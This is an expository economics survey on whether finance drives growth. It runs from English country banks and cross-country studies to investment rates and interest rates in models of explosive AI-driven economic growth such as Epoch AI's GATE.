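London banks were far from the new factories, but the number of banks outside London grew from about a dozen in 1750 to around 700 in the 1820s. These country banks were partnerships, limited by law to six partners, and around 1800 they had an average capital of £10,000 and a few hundred customers each. They issued banknotes, made loans and bought bills of exchange, which are written promises to pay on a set date. A manufacturer who received a bill from a customer could get cash immediately by selling it to the bank for slightly less than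 its face value.

Heblich and Trew (2019), in *Banking and Industrialization*, tested whether these banks affected industrial growth by comparing more than 10,500 parishes in England and Wales, excluding London. They used baptism records from 1813 to 1820, which list fathers' occupations, to count the men who worked in finance in each parish around 1817. About one parish in nine had any. They then measured how much industrial employment grew in each parish by 1881.

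A simple comparison could mislead, because bankers may have chosen places where they expected industry to grow. Heblich and Trew therefore used the post towns of Elizabeth I's postal system, which attracted bankers for a reason unrelated to industry. In the sixteenth century, royal messengers rode along six main roads from London and changed horses about every 24 kilometers, and the places where they stopped became post towns. Country bankers later favored these towns because the guarded mail routes let them carry gold to and from London safely. All else equal, a parish with one of the 69 post towns in the study had 38% more finance workers in 1817.

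The method compares industrial growth in post towns with growth in similar parishes nearby, and attributes the difference to the extra bankers. An increase of one standard deviation in finance employment, a typical difference between parishes, raised the growth of industrial employment by 0.93 percentage points a year, which adds up to about 80% more industrial jobs over 64 years.

Heblich and Trew support this with several checks. Post towns had not been larger than other towns or grown faster in earlier centuries. Places halfway between two post towns had slightly fewer bankers than expected and no extra growth. Banks had a stronger effect in industries that needed a lot of capital, such as iron and steel, and none in transport, where canals and railways were too expensive for a country bank to finance.

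The size of the post-town estimate is a reason to doubt it. It implies that a parish with one finance worker in 1817 had about 140% more industrial jobs in 1881 than a similar parish with none, while a simple comparison of parishes gives about 15%. Average industrial employment per parish grew by about 150% over these years, from 88 to 219 men, so the estimated effect of one finance worker is almost as large as the average parish's total growth.

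Heblich and Trew offer two explanations for the gap. The 1817 records may miscount bankers, and many banks that opened shortly before 1817 soon failed, so the simple comparison includes banks that could not have helped for long. Another possibility is that post towns had other advantages. Being a post town raises the measure of finance employment by only about a third of a unit, so the method triples the effect of any such advantage and attributes it to banks.

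Heblich and Trew calculate that if post towns had an advantage of about 11% over the 64 years for reasons other than banking, their evidence would no longer rule out the possibility that banks had no effect. They consider an advantage that large implausible, because it is as much as a parish gained from being on a coalfield. But it comes to only 0.16% a year, and these towns had had regular mail and travelers for more than two centuries.

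Banks may also have drawn industry away from other places. Parishes next to one with a bank gained a little industry, which suggests that factories did not simply move from neighbouring parishes. They could still have moved from farther away, in which case national industry would have grown by less than the local estimates imply.

The study begins in 1817, about half a century after the Industrial Revolution began, so it cannot show whether banks helped to start it. Wei (2024) covers 1750 to 1825 and finds that districts with better access to country banks took out more patents. A one-standard-deviation increase in access raised patenting by 15.6% of a standard deviation. The effect is modest, and the method relies partly on the same post towns. Still, the result is some evidence that short-term loans mattered early on, perhaps because they freed inventors and manufacturers to spend their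 own money on equipment.

### Finance as a precondition

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued in 1962 that banks were important to growth only in the countries that industrialized after England. The evidence supports his claim about England for the first decades of industrialization. When manufacturers started out, there was little banking outside London, the law restricted companies and interest rates, and the government was the largest borrower.

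Mill owners could pay for expansion out of profits because a small mill was already profitable and could be enlarged a few machines at a time. A railway earned nothing until a long stretch of track was complete, and no group of mill owners could have paid for the London and Birmingham out of the previous year's profits. Whether a takeoff needs outside finance therefore depends largely on how much a builder has to spend before any revenue comes in, compared with what the business already earns.

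Self-finance also limits growth, because a firm that can invest only its own profits cannot expand faster than those profits allow, however good its prospects. Cotton output grew at nearly 5% a year, which was exceptional for the time, but the industry began so small that it took decades to have much effect on the whole economy. The first industrial takeoff began without much help from banks or share markets, but better credit might have shortened that delay.

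## Statistical tests of whether finance drives growth

The history of a single country cannot show how fast it would have grown with better banks. Economists have therefore compared countries, industries or regions with different financial systems. Most of their tests find faster growth where finance is better developed. But it is hard to tell how much of the difference finance caused, and the relation has weakened in recent decades.

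### Two accounts of cause and effect

Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1911 that finance leads growth because bankers, by choosing which entrepreneurs to fund, decide which new products and methods get tried. Gerschenkron argued that in late industrializers such as Germany, the leading industries needed plants that cost far more than an early English cotton mill, and large investment banks supplied capital that owners could not have saved out of profits.

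Rousseau and Sylla (2003) make the broadest version of this claim in *Financial Systems, Economic Growth, and Globalization*. They argue that the Dutch Republic, Britain and the United States each acquired sound public finances, stable money, banks and securities markets early on, and then became the world's leading economy. Governments built these systems largely to pay for wars, so Rousseau and Sylla treat their origin as independent of economic growth. Their argument is too strong for Holland. Lenders returned there in the 1590s partly because tax receipts were rising, and cheap capital did not bring early industrialization.

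Robinson held the opposite view, that finance follows enterprise. On this view, growing firms want loans and insurance, and banks expand to sell them. The view has also had prominent supporters, including the economist Robert Lucas, who in 1988 called finance an "over-stressed" factor in growth.

If Robinson was right, fast-growing countries will have large banks even if the banks contribute nothing to growth. Checking which came first is of limited help, because banks and share markets may expand when investors expect a boom, without causing it. Something else, such as reliable courts, could also help both finance and growth.

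### Comparisons between countries

In 1993 Robert King and Levine compared 77 countries over the years 1960–1989, using an equation of the form

growth = α + β × finance + γ × other factors + error

Growth here is the average yearly increase in output per person, and finance is total cash and deposits in the financial system as a share of GDP. The other factors include starting income, education, political stability and trade policy. The coefficient β measures how much faster a country with more finance grew than an otherwise similar country with less.

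King and Levine's estimate of β implies that a country with finance at 60% of GDP grew almost one percentage point a year faster than a country at 20%. Those were the average levels in the fastest-growing and slowest-growing quarters of the sample. Growth in the two groups differed by about five points, so finance could account for a fifth of the gap. They also found a strong relation between the level of finance in 1960 and growth over the next thirty years.

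This rules out the simplest kind of reverse causation, but not the possibility that banks had grown in anticipation of a boom. To address this, Levine, Norman Loayza and Thorsten Beck looked for something that affects finance but has no other connection to growth. They chose the origin of a country's commercial law, which may be British, French, German or Scandinavian. Most countries got their legal system through conquest or colonization, and some legal traditions protect lenders better than others. But a legal tradition may also affect growth in other ways, for example through the general quality of the courts.

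The table gives examples of the estimated effects, all from Levine's survey.

| Study | Sample | Change in finance | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Levine | 77 countries, 1960–1989 | Bolivia's cash and deposits in 1960, from 10% to 23% of GDP | 0.4 points |
| Levine, Loayza and Beck | 71 countries, 1960–1995 | India's private credit, from 19.5% to 25% of GDP | 0.6 points |
| Levine, Loayza and Beck | 71 countries, 1960–1995 | Argentina's private credit, from 16% to 25% of GDP | more than 1 point |
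| Beck and Levine | data to 1998 | Mexico's bank credit, from 16% to 71% of GDP | 2.6 points |

Some of these effects are too large to take literally. Argentina is unlikely to have been able to add a percentage point to its growth rate, at a time when growth averaged about 1.8%, just by raising private credit to the level typical of developing countries. Levine treats such figures as illustrations because they don't account for how a country would achieve the increase.

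Levine and Sara Zervos studied 42 countries from 1976 to 1993 and found that growth was faster where investors traded shares more actively, while the total value of the market made no clear difference. This seems to support Hicks's argument that industry needs investors who can sell quickly, but Levine points out that news of an important invention could produce the same pattern. Investors would trade heavily because they disagreed about which firms would profit from it, and the invention itself would then cause the growth.

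### A century and a half of data

Rousseau and Sylla applied a similar equation to 17 countries between 1850 and 1997. They measured finance by broad money (cash and most bank deposits) at the start of each period and compared it with growth over the following years. Over the whole span, a country with broad money at 50% of GDP grew about a quarter of a percentage point a year faster than one at 30%. The difference was 0.4–0.5 points between 1850 and 1929, but after 1945 it practically disappeared once they controlled for trade and government spending.

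The stronger result for the early period fits Gerschenkron's view that finance matters most while a country is industrializing. But the evidence for reverse causation, from growth to finance, is also strongest in that period. When Rousseau and Sylla used growth to predict finance, they found that faster growth went with more finance before 1930, but not after 1945. Broad money is also an awkward measure of finance for these years because it rises as people leave farming and begin to use banks, so it partly tracks industrialization itself.

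The Dutch and English financial revolutions came too early for this sample. Economists have studied them with time-series tests, which check whether data on past changes in finance improve predictions of later investment or trade based on past investment or trade alone. Rousseau and Sylla (2005) used this method for the United States between 1790 and 1850, comparing bank and share-market activity with investment and the number of new corporations, and concluded that finance led. Rousseau reached the same conclusion for the Dutch Republic, England and Japan in *Historical Perspectives on Financial Development and Economic Growth*. These tests show only which changes came first, and finance could also have grown first because investors correctly expected a boom.

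### Industries that need outside money

*Financial Dependence and Growth* (Rajan and Zingales, 1996) compares industries rather than whole economies. Some industries need more outside money than others, perhaps because their plants are expensive or take years to earn anything. If finance helps growth, these industries should benefit most from a good financial system.

They tested this on 36 industries in 41 countries during the 1980s. To measure each industry's need for outside money, they looked at the United States, where they assumed firms could raise about as much as they wanted. American machinery makers paid for 45% of their investment with outside money, and drinks makers for only 8%. Rajan and Zingales measured a country's financial development by the value of its share market plus domestic credit, which came to 98% of GDP in Italy and 46% in the Philippines. They then estimated how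 much an industry's need for money and a country's supply of it mattered in combination:

extra growth = δ × (0.45 − 0.08) × (0.98 − 0.46)

The results imply that δ is about 6.8 percentage points. At that value, machinery's annual growth advantage over drinks should be 1.3 points larger in Italy than in the Philippines. The actual difference was 3.4 points.

This is much better evidence than a comparison of national growth rates. Comparing two industries within Italy cancels out anything that helped all Italian industries equally, such as good schools or a national boom. Bankers who expected Italy to grow would also have no particular reason to favor machinery over drinks.

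They would have a reason if they expected machinery to do well everywhere. Fisman and Love (2003), in *Financial Dependence and Growth Revisited*, argue that the test may really measure how well a financial system responds when an industry's prospects improve around the world. That would still be a benefit of finance, but it would come more from moving money quickly than from meeting an industry's permanent need for it. The method also doesn't measure the effect on total growth. Machinery could have expanded by drawing workers away from the drinks industry, with no gain for Italy as a whole.

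### Bank branches in the United States

American states used to restrict where banks could open branches. In 1975 only 14 states let banks open them anywhere within their borders, according to Jayaratne and Strahan's *The Benefits of Branching*. By 1990 all but three did. Because states changed their laws in different years, economists could compare the change in growth after each reform with the change over the same period in states that had not yet reformed.

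Jayaratne and Strahan (1996), in *The Finance-Growth Nexus*, studied 35 US states that relaxed restrictions on bank branching and found that income and output per person grew significantly faster afterwards. Later county-level estimates put the short-run gain at up to 1.2 percentage points a year in metropolitan areas and about 0.8 points elsewhere. Bank lending did not clearly increase. Jayaratne and Strahan attribute the faster growth to better lending decisions, with well-run banks taking business from badly run ones.

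This design handles reverse causation better than the others because the states shared a currency and a national government, and the law changed on a known date. But legislators might have reformed banking because they expected their state's economy to change. Levine notes that the reforms did not follow the business cycle, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

A newer objection is that when states reform at different times, the usual method compares late reformers partly with early ones, which can distort the result if a reform's effect builds up over time. Zdrojewski and Butler (2021), in *Are two-way fixed-effect difference-in-differences estimates blowing smoke?*, repeated the analysis and found that the estimates depend on how many years the data cover. They also tested the method on cigarette purchases, which branching laws should not affect.

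Spierdijk, IJtsma and Shaffer (2021) allowed for growth spilling over between counties and still found that reforms within a state raised growth, though only after a delay. They found no significant effect from laws that let banks expand across state lines. *Interstate Banking Deregulation* offers a likely reason, finding that personal income growth rose by 1.2 percentage points a year relative to other states, but only where banks built networks across state lines.

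Jerzmanowski (2016), in *Finance and Sources of Growth*, finds that branching made manufacturing productivity grow faster, so the rise in measured growth did not come only from larger banks. The American evidence is therefore fairly convincing that better banks help growth, but it gives much less support to the idea that more credit does. Rajeev Dehejia and Adriana Lleras-Muney, whose work Levine describes, found that state deposit insurance often led banks to lend indiscriminately, and that this harmed growth.

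### When more credit stops helping

Peter Rousseau and Paul Wachtel reported in 2011 that the benefit of finance disappeared when they added more recent years to the data. The following year, two research groups circulated papers suggesting that a large enough financial sector might even slow growth. One of these papers, *Too much finance?* (Arcand, Berkes and Panizza, published in 2015), estimated that further credit begins to reduce growth when loans to households and firms reach 100% of GDP.

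*Too Much Finance Redux* (Arcand, Berkes and Panizza, 2026) repeated the exercise with data up to 2019. Because earlier studies had each picked one period, it ran the analysis for every possible starting year. In a linear model, extra credit worth 10% of GDP was associated with about 0.4 percentage points more growth a year in 1970–1989, but only 0.1 points in 2000–2019, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

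A curve fits the recent data better than a straight line. For 104 countries in 2000–2019, Arcand and colleagues estimate that credit contributes

0.0342 × C − 0.000142 × C²

percentage points to yearly growth, where C is private credit as a percentage of GDP at the start. The contribution is largest when C is about 120. Moving from 60% to 120% adds half a point to growth, and moving on to 180% takes the half point away again. In most of their estimates the peak falls between 70% and 120% of GDP.

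Such a peak could have several causes. Large financial sectors may attract talented people who would be more useful elsewhere, and heavy borrowing makes banking crises more likely. Private credit also includes mortgages on existing houses, which add nothing to the stock of capital.

Critics doubt that the downward part of the curve is real. Rich countries tend to have a lot of credit, and they tend to grow slowly because they have already caught up. William Cline showed that this alone could produce a curve of this shape. Arcand and colleagues adjust for starting income, but a simple adjustment may not remove the whole effect. A VoxEU column instead compared countries that spent years above a high credit threshold with countries that did not. Even above 119% of GDP, it found no large and statistically significant long-run harm, and some evidence of a benefit. There is therefore better evidence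 for the fading of the straight-line relation than for actual damage from too much credit.

Publication bias also weakens the older results. Journals are more likely to publish positive, statistically significant estimates, so the average published estimate is too high. *The effect of financial development on economic growth* (Bijlsma, Kool and Non, 2018) analyzed 551 estimates from 68 studies and found clear signs of this bias. After correcting for it, the paper estimates that a 10% increase in private credit, such as from 50% to 55% of GDP, raises growth by 0.09 percentage points. The figure that Levine, Loayza and Beck used for India implies 0.24 points for the same change. With the corrected figure, India's gain in the table falls from 0.6 points to about 0.2.

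Two other surveys also detect publication bias. *Quest for the General Effect Size of Finance on Growth* draws on 3,561 estimates from 177 studies, and *The financial development and growth nexus* concludes that a positive effect remains after allowing for the bias. Finance probably adds a few tenths of a percentage point to annual growth in most countries, and perhaps a full point after an unusually good reform.

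### Applying the results to AI

The 27 points that explosive growth would add are more than twenty times the largest credible effect of any reform in these studies. The estimates cannot sensibly be extrapolated that far, because at the corrected rate of 0.09 points for each 10% increase in private credit, credit would have to grow more than a trillionfold.

The countries are also different. King and Levine typically compared finance at 20% of GDP with finance at 60%, while the richest economies today are near or beyond the point where Arcand and colleagues find no further gain. Philippe Aghion, Peter Howitt and David Mayer-Foulkes found that finance helps poorer countries catch up with the technological leaders but does not directly raise long-run growth. An AI-driven takeoff would presumably begin among the leaders, which could not benefit from catching up.

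These findings don't mean that AI companies will have all the money they need. The studies average over whole economies and usually over five to thirty years, so a three-year shortage of funds in one fast-growing industry would hardly show up. Most of them also measure bank credit, which leaves out venture capital and much of the lending by investment funds. No country in the samples tried to invest on the scale that explosive growth might require, and a country with more credit than it can use well at 3% growth can still have too little at 30%.

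Rajan and Zingales's result probably transfers best to AI, because it concerns differences between industries. How much it matters depends on how much of their investment AI builders can fund themselves.

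## Investment rates in models of explosive AI growth

No economy in the statistical studies grew at close to 30% a year, so estimates of the investment needed for such growth have to come from arithmetic and growth models. At today's ratio of capital to output, the world could not grow by 30% a year even if people consumed nothing. Models that produce explosive growth therefore assume that AI lets each unit of capital produce much more.

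### The investment rate that growth requires

Suppose an economy produces $100 billion a year with buildings and machines worth $300 billion. Its capital-output ratio, the value of the capital stock divided by a year's output, is 3. If 5% of the capital wears out or becomes obsolete each year, replacing it costs $15 billion. To grow by 2% with the same ratio, the economy also has to add 2% to its capital, which costs another $6 billion. Gross investment is then $21 billion, or 21% of output. In general, when capital grows as fast as output,

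investment rate = (growth rate + depreciation rate) × capital-output ratio

| Growth of output | Ratio 3, depreciation 5% | Ratio 1, depreciation 5% | Ratio 1, depreciation 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 21% | 7% | 22% |
| 10% | 45% | 15% | 30% |
| 30% | 105% | 35% | 50% |

The world as a whole cannot invest 105% of its output. With a ratio of 3, its growth could not exceed about 28% even if it invested all its output. With a ratio of 1, growth of 30% takes 35% of output. The last column is closer to an economy that relies heavily on computer chips, which lose value much faster than buildings.

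A ratio of about 3 is realistic for the world today. According to *GATE* (2025), a technical paper by the research group Epoch AI, the world saves about 27% of its output, and capital loses about 6% of its value each year. If output grows by 3% a year, the formula gives a ratio of 0.27 ÷ 0.09, which is 3.

Output can grow faster than capital for a time, for example when firms put idle machines to work or better software gets more out of existing chips. The capital-output ratio then falls, and growth needs less investment than the table shows. Once the ratio stops falling, the formula applies again.

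### The highest investment rates on record

China's investment rate peaked at about 47% of GDP around 2011, and Singapore's reached a similar level in the mid-1980s. With a capital-to-output ratio of 3 and 5% depreciation, an investment rate of 47% supports growth of almost 11% a year, close to what China achieved at the time.

Governments have redirected even larger shares of output in wartime. At the height of the Second World War, the United States devoted about two fifths of its output to the war and Britain around half. Taxes, rationing and war bonds held down household consumption. But most of this spending went on soldiers and weapons, which do not produce further output, and the effort lasted only a few years. The United States could also draw on workers and factories left idle by the Depression. The war shows how much a determined government can take from consumption, but not that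 savers would willingly give up as much for decades.

If 47% of output is the most a society will invest in peacetime, growth of 30% requires a capital-output ratio of no more than 1.3 with 5% depreciation, or 0.9 with 20%. If people save only 27% of output, as they do now, these limits fall to about 0.8 and 0.5. So either each unit of capital has to produce at least twice as much as it does today, or people have to save a larger share of output than any country has saved in peacetime.

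### How automated labor could raise output per unit of capital

Many growth models assume that more workers can get more out of the same machines. In GATE's default settings, output is proportional to

K^0.35 × L^0.65

where K is the capital stock and L is the amount of work done by people and AI systems together. If AI multiplied L by ten and K stayed the same, output would rise about 4.5 times and the capital-output ratio would fall from 3 to less than 0.7.

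That figure leaves out the capital AI systems need. The world has about 3.6 billion workers and produces about $110 trillion a year, so at a capital-to-output ratio of 3 its capital is worth $330 trillion. If the equipment to replace one worker costs $15,000, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, multiplying the workforce by ten costs another $486 trillion. The ratio then falls only to about 1.7, and growth of 30% would take at least 58% of output.

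The cost per worker could be much lower. The first essay in a 2026 online series on automated economies, *AI industrial takeoff part 1*, estimates that one server can do the work of about 130 people. The server costs $425,000 including its share of the building, cooling and power supply, or roughly $3,300 per worker. At that price the ratio falls to about 0.9, and growth of 30% requires investing 31% of output. But the estimate depends on how much computing it takes to match a human brain, and plausible figures for that span four orders of magnitude. It also leaves out the robots needed for physical work.

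A more basic objection is that extra workers may not get more out of a machine. A full steel furnace does not produce more steel when more people or robots tend it. The essay therefore assumes that each industry keeps using today's methods and the same amount of equipment per unit of output. It combines US government tables of what 398 industries buy from one another with the equipment each industry needs, then calculates how fast these industries could expand together if robots and AI did all the work and owners reinvested everything.

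Even if production methods stay the same, output per unit of capital can rise in two ways. Machines can run for more hours. American construction firms, for example, work about 40 hours a week, so their equipment is idle for most of the other 128. The economy can also shift towards industries such as machinery and metals, whose products help to build more capital. A later essay in the series, *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, adds that production without people needs fewer offices and driver's cabs.

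The first essay finds that, after allowing for construction delays and the rising cost of mining, the automated economy could double in 1.2 years if plants ran at the pace of a national emergency, and in nine months if they ran nonstop. An economy growing 30% a year doubles in about 2.6 years. Since growth is roughly proportional to the share of output reinvested, 30% growth would take about 45% of output after depreciation at the emergency pace and 28% with plants running nonstop. Recorded peacetime investment rates are measured before depreciation, and after subtracting it, none reaches 45%.

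The essay says that the economy could double in about two years even with moderate saving. Its example of a 2.2-year doubling time implies that people reinvest slightly more than half of net output, which is moderate only by the standards of its model.

### Growth from reinvested profits

British cotton mills expanded mainly out of their own profits. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* examines whether a fully automated group of factories could do the same, with only a little outside money to start. If the group's capital K can grow at rate g by itself, and outsiders invest a share s of the ordinary economy's output Y, then each year K increases by

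g × K + s × Y

The second term matters most at the beginning, when K is small. US private investment in buildings and equipment, including housing, is about 13% of GDP. If all of it went to the automated factories, total output would double in about five years. If outsiders invested only 0.1% of GDP, doubling would take about twelve years. Investing 130 times less therefore delays the doubling by about seven years but does not change the rate at which the factories eventually grow.

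This result depends on owners taking no profits for years and on factories always being able to buy the materials they need. It also starts from full automation, so it leaves out the cost of developing the AI and robots. Once a takeoff has reached that stage, though, a shortage of outside finance would mostly delay it.

The essay's more detailed model divides the US economy into 71 sectors and tracks how quickly each can expand. It uses energy production as a rough measure of the whole economy, because energy production is slow to expand and every other industry depends on it. The table shows how many years energy production takes to grow when plants run around the clock and households never consume less than they do today.

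| Share of output saved | Doubling, no construction delay | Doubling, half-year delay | Quadrupling, half-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything above today's consumption | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 6.0 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 8.5 years |

With a half-year delay and a saving rate of 30%, close to today's, energy production grows by about 14% a year until it first doubles and about 24% a year until it doubles again. If people save 50%, growth passes 30% a year during the second doubling. Saving more than about 70% makes no difference, because the industries that produce machinery, metals and buildings are too small at first to use the extra money.

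### Epoch AI's GATE model

The essays take full automation as given, whereas GATE includes the investment needed to reach it. The model has three modules:

- The AI development module turns spending on chips and research into effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms.
- The automation module turns effective compute into work. Training AI systems with more of it lets them do a larger share of all tasks, and the rest of it runs "digital workers" on those tasks.
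- The macroeconomic module combines people, digital workers and capital to produce output, and part of that output pays for more AI.

GATE also allows for the weak links that Jones stresses, so each additional digital worker adds less to output as long as people still have to do some tasks.

Each year, an imaginary planner divides this economy's output between consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, and research on hardware and software. The planner tries to make a typical household as well off as possible over the long run, valuing consumption a year from now about 5% less than consumption today. In the basic version, the planner knows exactly how AI will develop.

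Adjustment costs, which rise with the speed at which capital is built, stop the planner from building everything at once. Adding an amount I of ordinary capital to a stock K costs

I + a × I² ÷ (2K)

where a is one year by default. Expanding the stock by 10% in a year costs 5% more than the normal price of the new capital. To grow by 30% with 5% depreciation, an economy has to add 35%, which costs 17.5% extra. If the capital-output ratio is 1, this raises the necessary investment rate from 35% to 41%.

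Costs rise much faster for computing hardware, because chip factories take about two years to build and depend on specialized suppliers. If the existing hardware is worth S at current prices and the planner wants to add a fraction x of it in one year, the cost at GATE's default values is

(S ÷ 8) × ((1 + 2x)⁴ − 1)

If existing hardware is worth $1 trillion, buying another $1 trillion of it within a year costs $10 trillion. If the planner spends $20 trillion instead, the world gets only 28% more new hardware. These costs reflect shortages of factories, materials and skills, so cheaper loans would not remove them.

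### GATE's results

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the planner's optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. The earlier article that introduced the model, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), gave about 20%.

The planner spends this much because the possible gain is so large. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would earn much of that income for its owners. Reaching full automation even a few years earlier could therefore justify spending trillions in advance. Part of this gain would come at workers' expense, though, so $50 trillion is a better guide to what investors could earn than to how much richer the world would become.

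Growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and growth passes 30% a year when AI can do roughly 50–70% of them. In the default simulation, world output grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call "far too aggressive to be plausible". The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which updates 12 indicators of an AI takeoff monthly, reports no decisive evidence of one so far.

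Potlogea and Ho then added three frictions to make the model more realistic. Under the first, developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, which on its own hardly changes investment in 2025. Under the second, investors think there is an even chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks. Together, these two reduce investment in 2025 from 24% of world output to about 15%. The third prevents workers from moving to other tasks when AI takes over their own. With all three, output grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and growth still becomes explosive at around full automation.

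Epoch AI warns that GATE's results depend on its assumptions and are not forecasts. It considers the exact numbers unreliable and says some may come from errors in solving for the planner's best choice. GATE also assumes that software can replace people in every task without robots, which tends to overstate growth, but it leaves out technological progress outside AI, which would make growth faster.

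GATE's default starting capital stock of $450 trillion also deserves some caution, because it is calculated by dividing saving by depreciation, as if the world economy were not growing. Allowing for 3% growth gives $300 trillion. With the larger figure, replacing worn-out ordinary capital takes about 27% of world output each year, as much as the world saves. If AI took another 24%, total investment would have to reach 51% of output to keep ordinary capital from shrinking. If saving stayed at 27%, only 3% of output would be left for housing, roads and all other ordinary capital, and their total value would fall by almost 6% a year.

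### A planner in place of banks and markets

The planner can let houses wear out and put the savings into data centers. In a market economy, AI companies would have to compete with home buyers, governments and other firms for those savings, probably by paying higher interest.

GATE contains no lenders, and its planner never defaults or pays a spread. According to its technical paper, the model cannot give prices, wages or interest rates. In Hausmann and colleagues' growth formula, the first friction resembles an increase in τ, because investors keep less of what their projects earn, and the uncertainty about automation lowers their expected return, r. None of the frictions raises the cost of finance, ρ, by making it harder to move money from savers to firms.

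GATE therefore cannot show whether finance would be a binding constraint. Its 24% figure is an estimate of how much would be worth investing if money could move freely and the model's other assumptions were right.

Actual investment is far lower. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025. GATE's $25 trillion is about 65 times as much. The comparison is rough because other firms also invest in AI and these five spend some of their capital on other things, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

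Potlogea and Ho say they do not know why the gap is so large. They suggest that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes, may doubt that AI can do physical work cheaply, or may know something about AI that the model gets wrong. They do not list a shortage of finance as a possible reason.

A shortage of finance is unlikely to explain most of the gap. If investors believed in returns as high as GATE implies, AI companies could offer them much better terms than other borrowers do and still make a profit. The 65-fold gap more likely means that investors doubt the returns or that GATE overestimates them. A smaller gap, such as a company investing half of what it would like to, could well be due to a shortage of finance, but GATE would not reveal it.

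### Davidson's assumed spending path

In an earlier model, the growth rate of AI spending is simply an assumption. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimates how long it would take to get from AI that can readily automate 20% of the mental work in the economy to AI that can automate all of it. Davidson's best guess is that training the more capable AI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute.

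In this model, spending speeds up once AI can automate about 6% of this work, when investors and governments "wake up" to its potential. From then on:

- total spending on AI chips doubles about every three years;
- the share of those chips used for the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a limit;
- spending on hardware research grows by about 17% a year, up to 1% of world GDP;
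- spending on software research grows by about 25% a year.

In one model of AI growth, spending on a single training run can rise to about 1% of world GDP, but AI usually reaches full automation before spending gets that high. Across many simulations, the median time from 20% to 100% automation is about three years.

Davidson based the model's growth in chip spending on recent semiconductor sales, the time it takes to build a chip factory and the expansion of weapons production in wartime. The money could come from AI companies' revenue or from outside investors, but the model does not calculate how much either could provide. Like GATE, it assumes the funding will be available.

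The model gives some idea of how much a shortage of finance would matter. Soon after the wake-up, and before AI speeds up research, chip spending grows by about 22% a year, the computing power that a dollar buys by about 23%, and the efficiency of software by 31%. Together, these raise effective compute by about 76% a year, not counting the shift of existing chips to the largest training run. If a shortage of finance halved the growth in chip spending, the total would fall to about 65%, slowing progress by only about one seventh, provided that research was still funded.

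So far, spending has risen faster than Davidson assumed. Wachter and Wachter report forecasts that the five largest firms would roughly double their capital spending in 2026. Part of that money pays for buildings and power equipment, so chip spending may have grown at a different rate, but these firms clearly raised money faster than his model required.

### Models from 2026

Several models from 2026 treat saving in more detail. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) is unusual because it includes investment funds, which collect households' savings, own both ordinary capital and AI capital, and rent them to firms. But the funds are perfectly competitive and risk-neutral, so every dollar that households save pays for capital, and both kinds of capital have the same expected return. The model therefore leaves out failures of intermediation, though adjustment costs can still slow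 investment.

Other models are about how much saving a takeoff needs to continue. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), production generates data that helps firms automate more tasks, and growth becomes explosive as long as the saving rate stays above some positive level. This is a mathematical result about the long run, so even a low saving rate could be enough, but explosive growth might take a long time to arrive.

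*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) separates saving out of wages from saving out of the income that capital and AI earn. It defines a point at which saving out of capital and AI income alone can maintain the automated economy and pay for further automation. If AI shifts income from workers to owners, and owners save a larger share of it, a takeoff could create part of the saving it needs, as in Lewis's account of industrialization. That saving would arrive only after AI had begun to earn large profits, so it could not pay for the first wave of investment.

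Models also differ on when to invest. GATE's planner spends heavily at the start. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) finds that the best AI investment rate first falls and later rises. In this model, AI's main early benefit is faster research, but the gains shrink as good ideas become harder to find. Automation matters more later, as it spreads through the economy. If this is right, the largest demand for funds could come decades after the first boom.

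Wachter and Wachter work in the opposite direction from GATE. They start from the investment that firms are making and expect to make through 2027, and calculate the size of the productivity boom that would match it. Their premise is that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow as fast as their spending. A model with a planner leaves out this risk.

Many forecasts of growth are far below 30%. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports that published estimates of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%. The research organization RAND finds that AI that can replace people completely adds an average of 3.8 percentage points more to annual growth than AI that only assists them. If the capital-output ratio stayed at 3, this extra growth would require investing about an additional 11% of output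 each year. An economy that now invests 21% of its output would have to invest about 32%, well below what China and Singapore invested.

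## Interest rates and the supply of saving in an AI boom

A planner like the one in GATE can make the world save more, but in a market economy households decide how much to save. If they expect a takeoff to make them much richer soon, they have a reason to save less, and only a higher interest rate would persuade them to keep saving as much as before. The increase needed depends on who expects to gain from AI and how certain they are.

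### Why expected riches raise interest rates

A household that consumes $50,000 this year and expects to consume $65,000 next year values an extra dollar more now than it will next year, when it can afford 30% more. If the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion as consumption rises, the household will save a dollar today only in return for about $1.31 next year, including about a cent for waiting. If it expected its consumption to grow by only 2%, $1.03 would be enough.

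The Ramsey rule, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, puts this in general form:

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and ρ is impatience, the extra return people want just for waiting. In Hausmann and colleagues' formula, ρ was the interest rate. The parameter γ measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. When γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much.

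If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, growth of 2% a year implies an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. But economists usually choose values of γ between 0.5 and 5, and across that range 30% growth implies interest rates from 16% to 151%.

An interest rate of 31% would not stop projects that earn more than that. In Erdil and Besiroglu's example, the computing equipment to replace one worker costs $15,000. Interest at 31% and depreciation at 20% would come to $7,650 a year, which is less than the roughly $14,000 that the average worker in the world earns.

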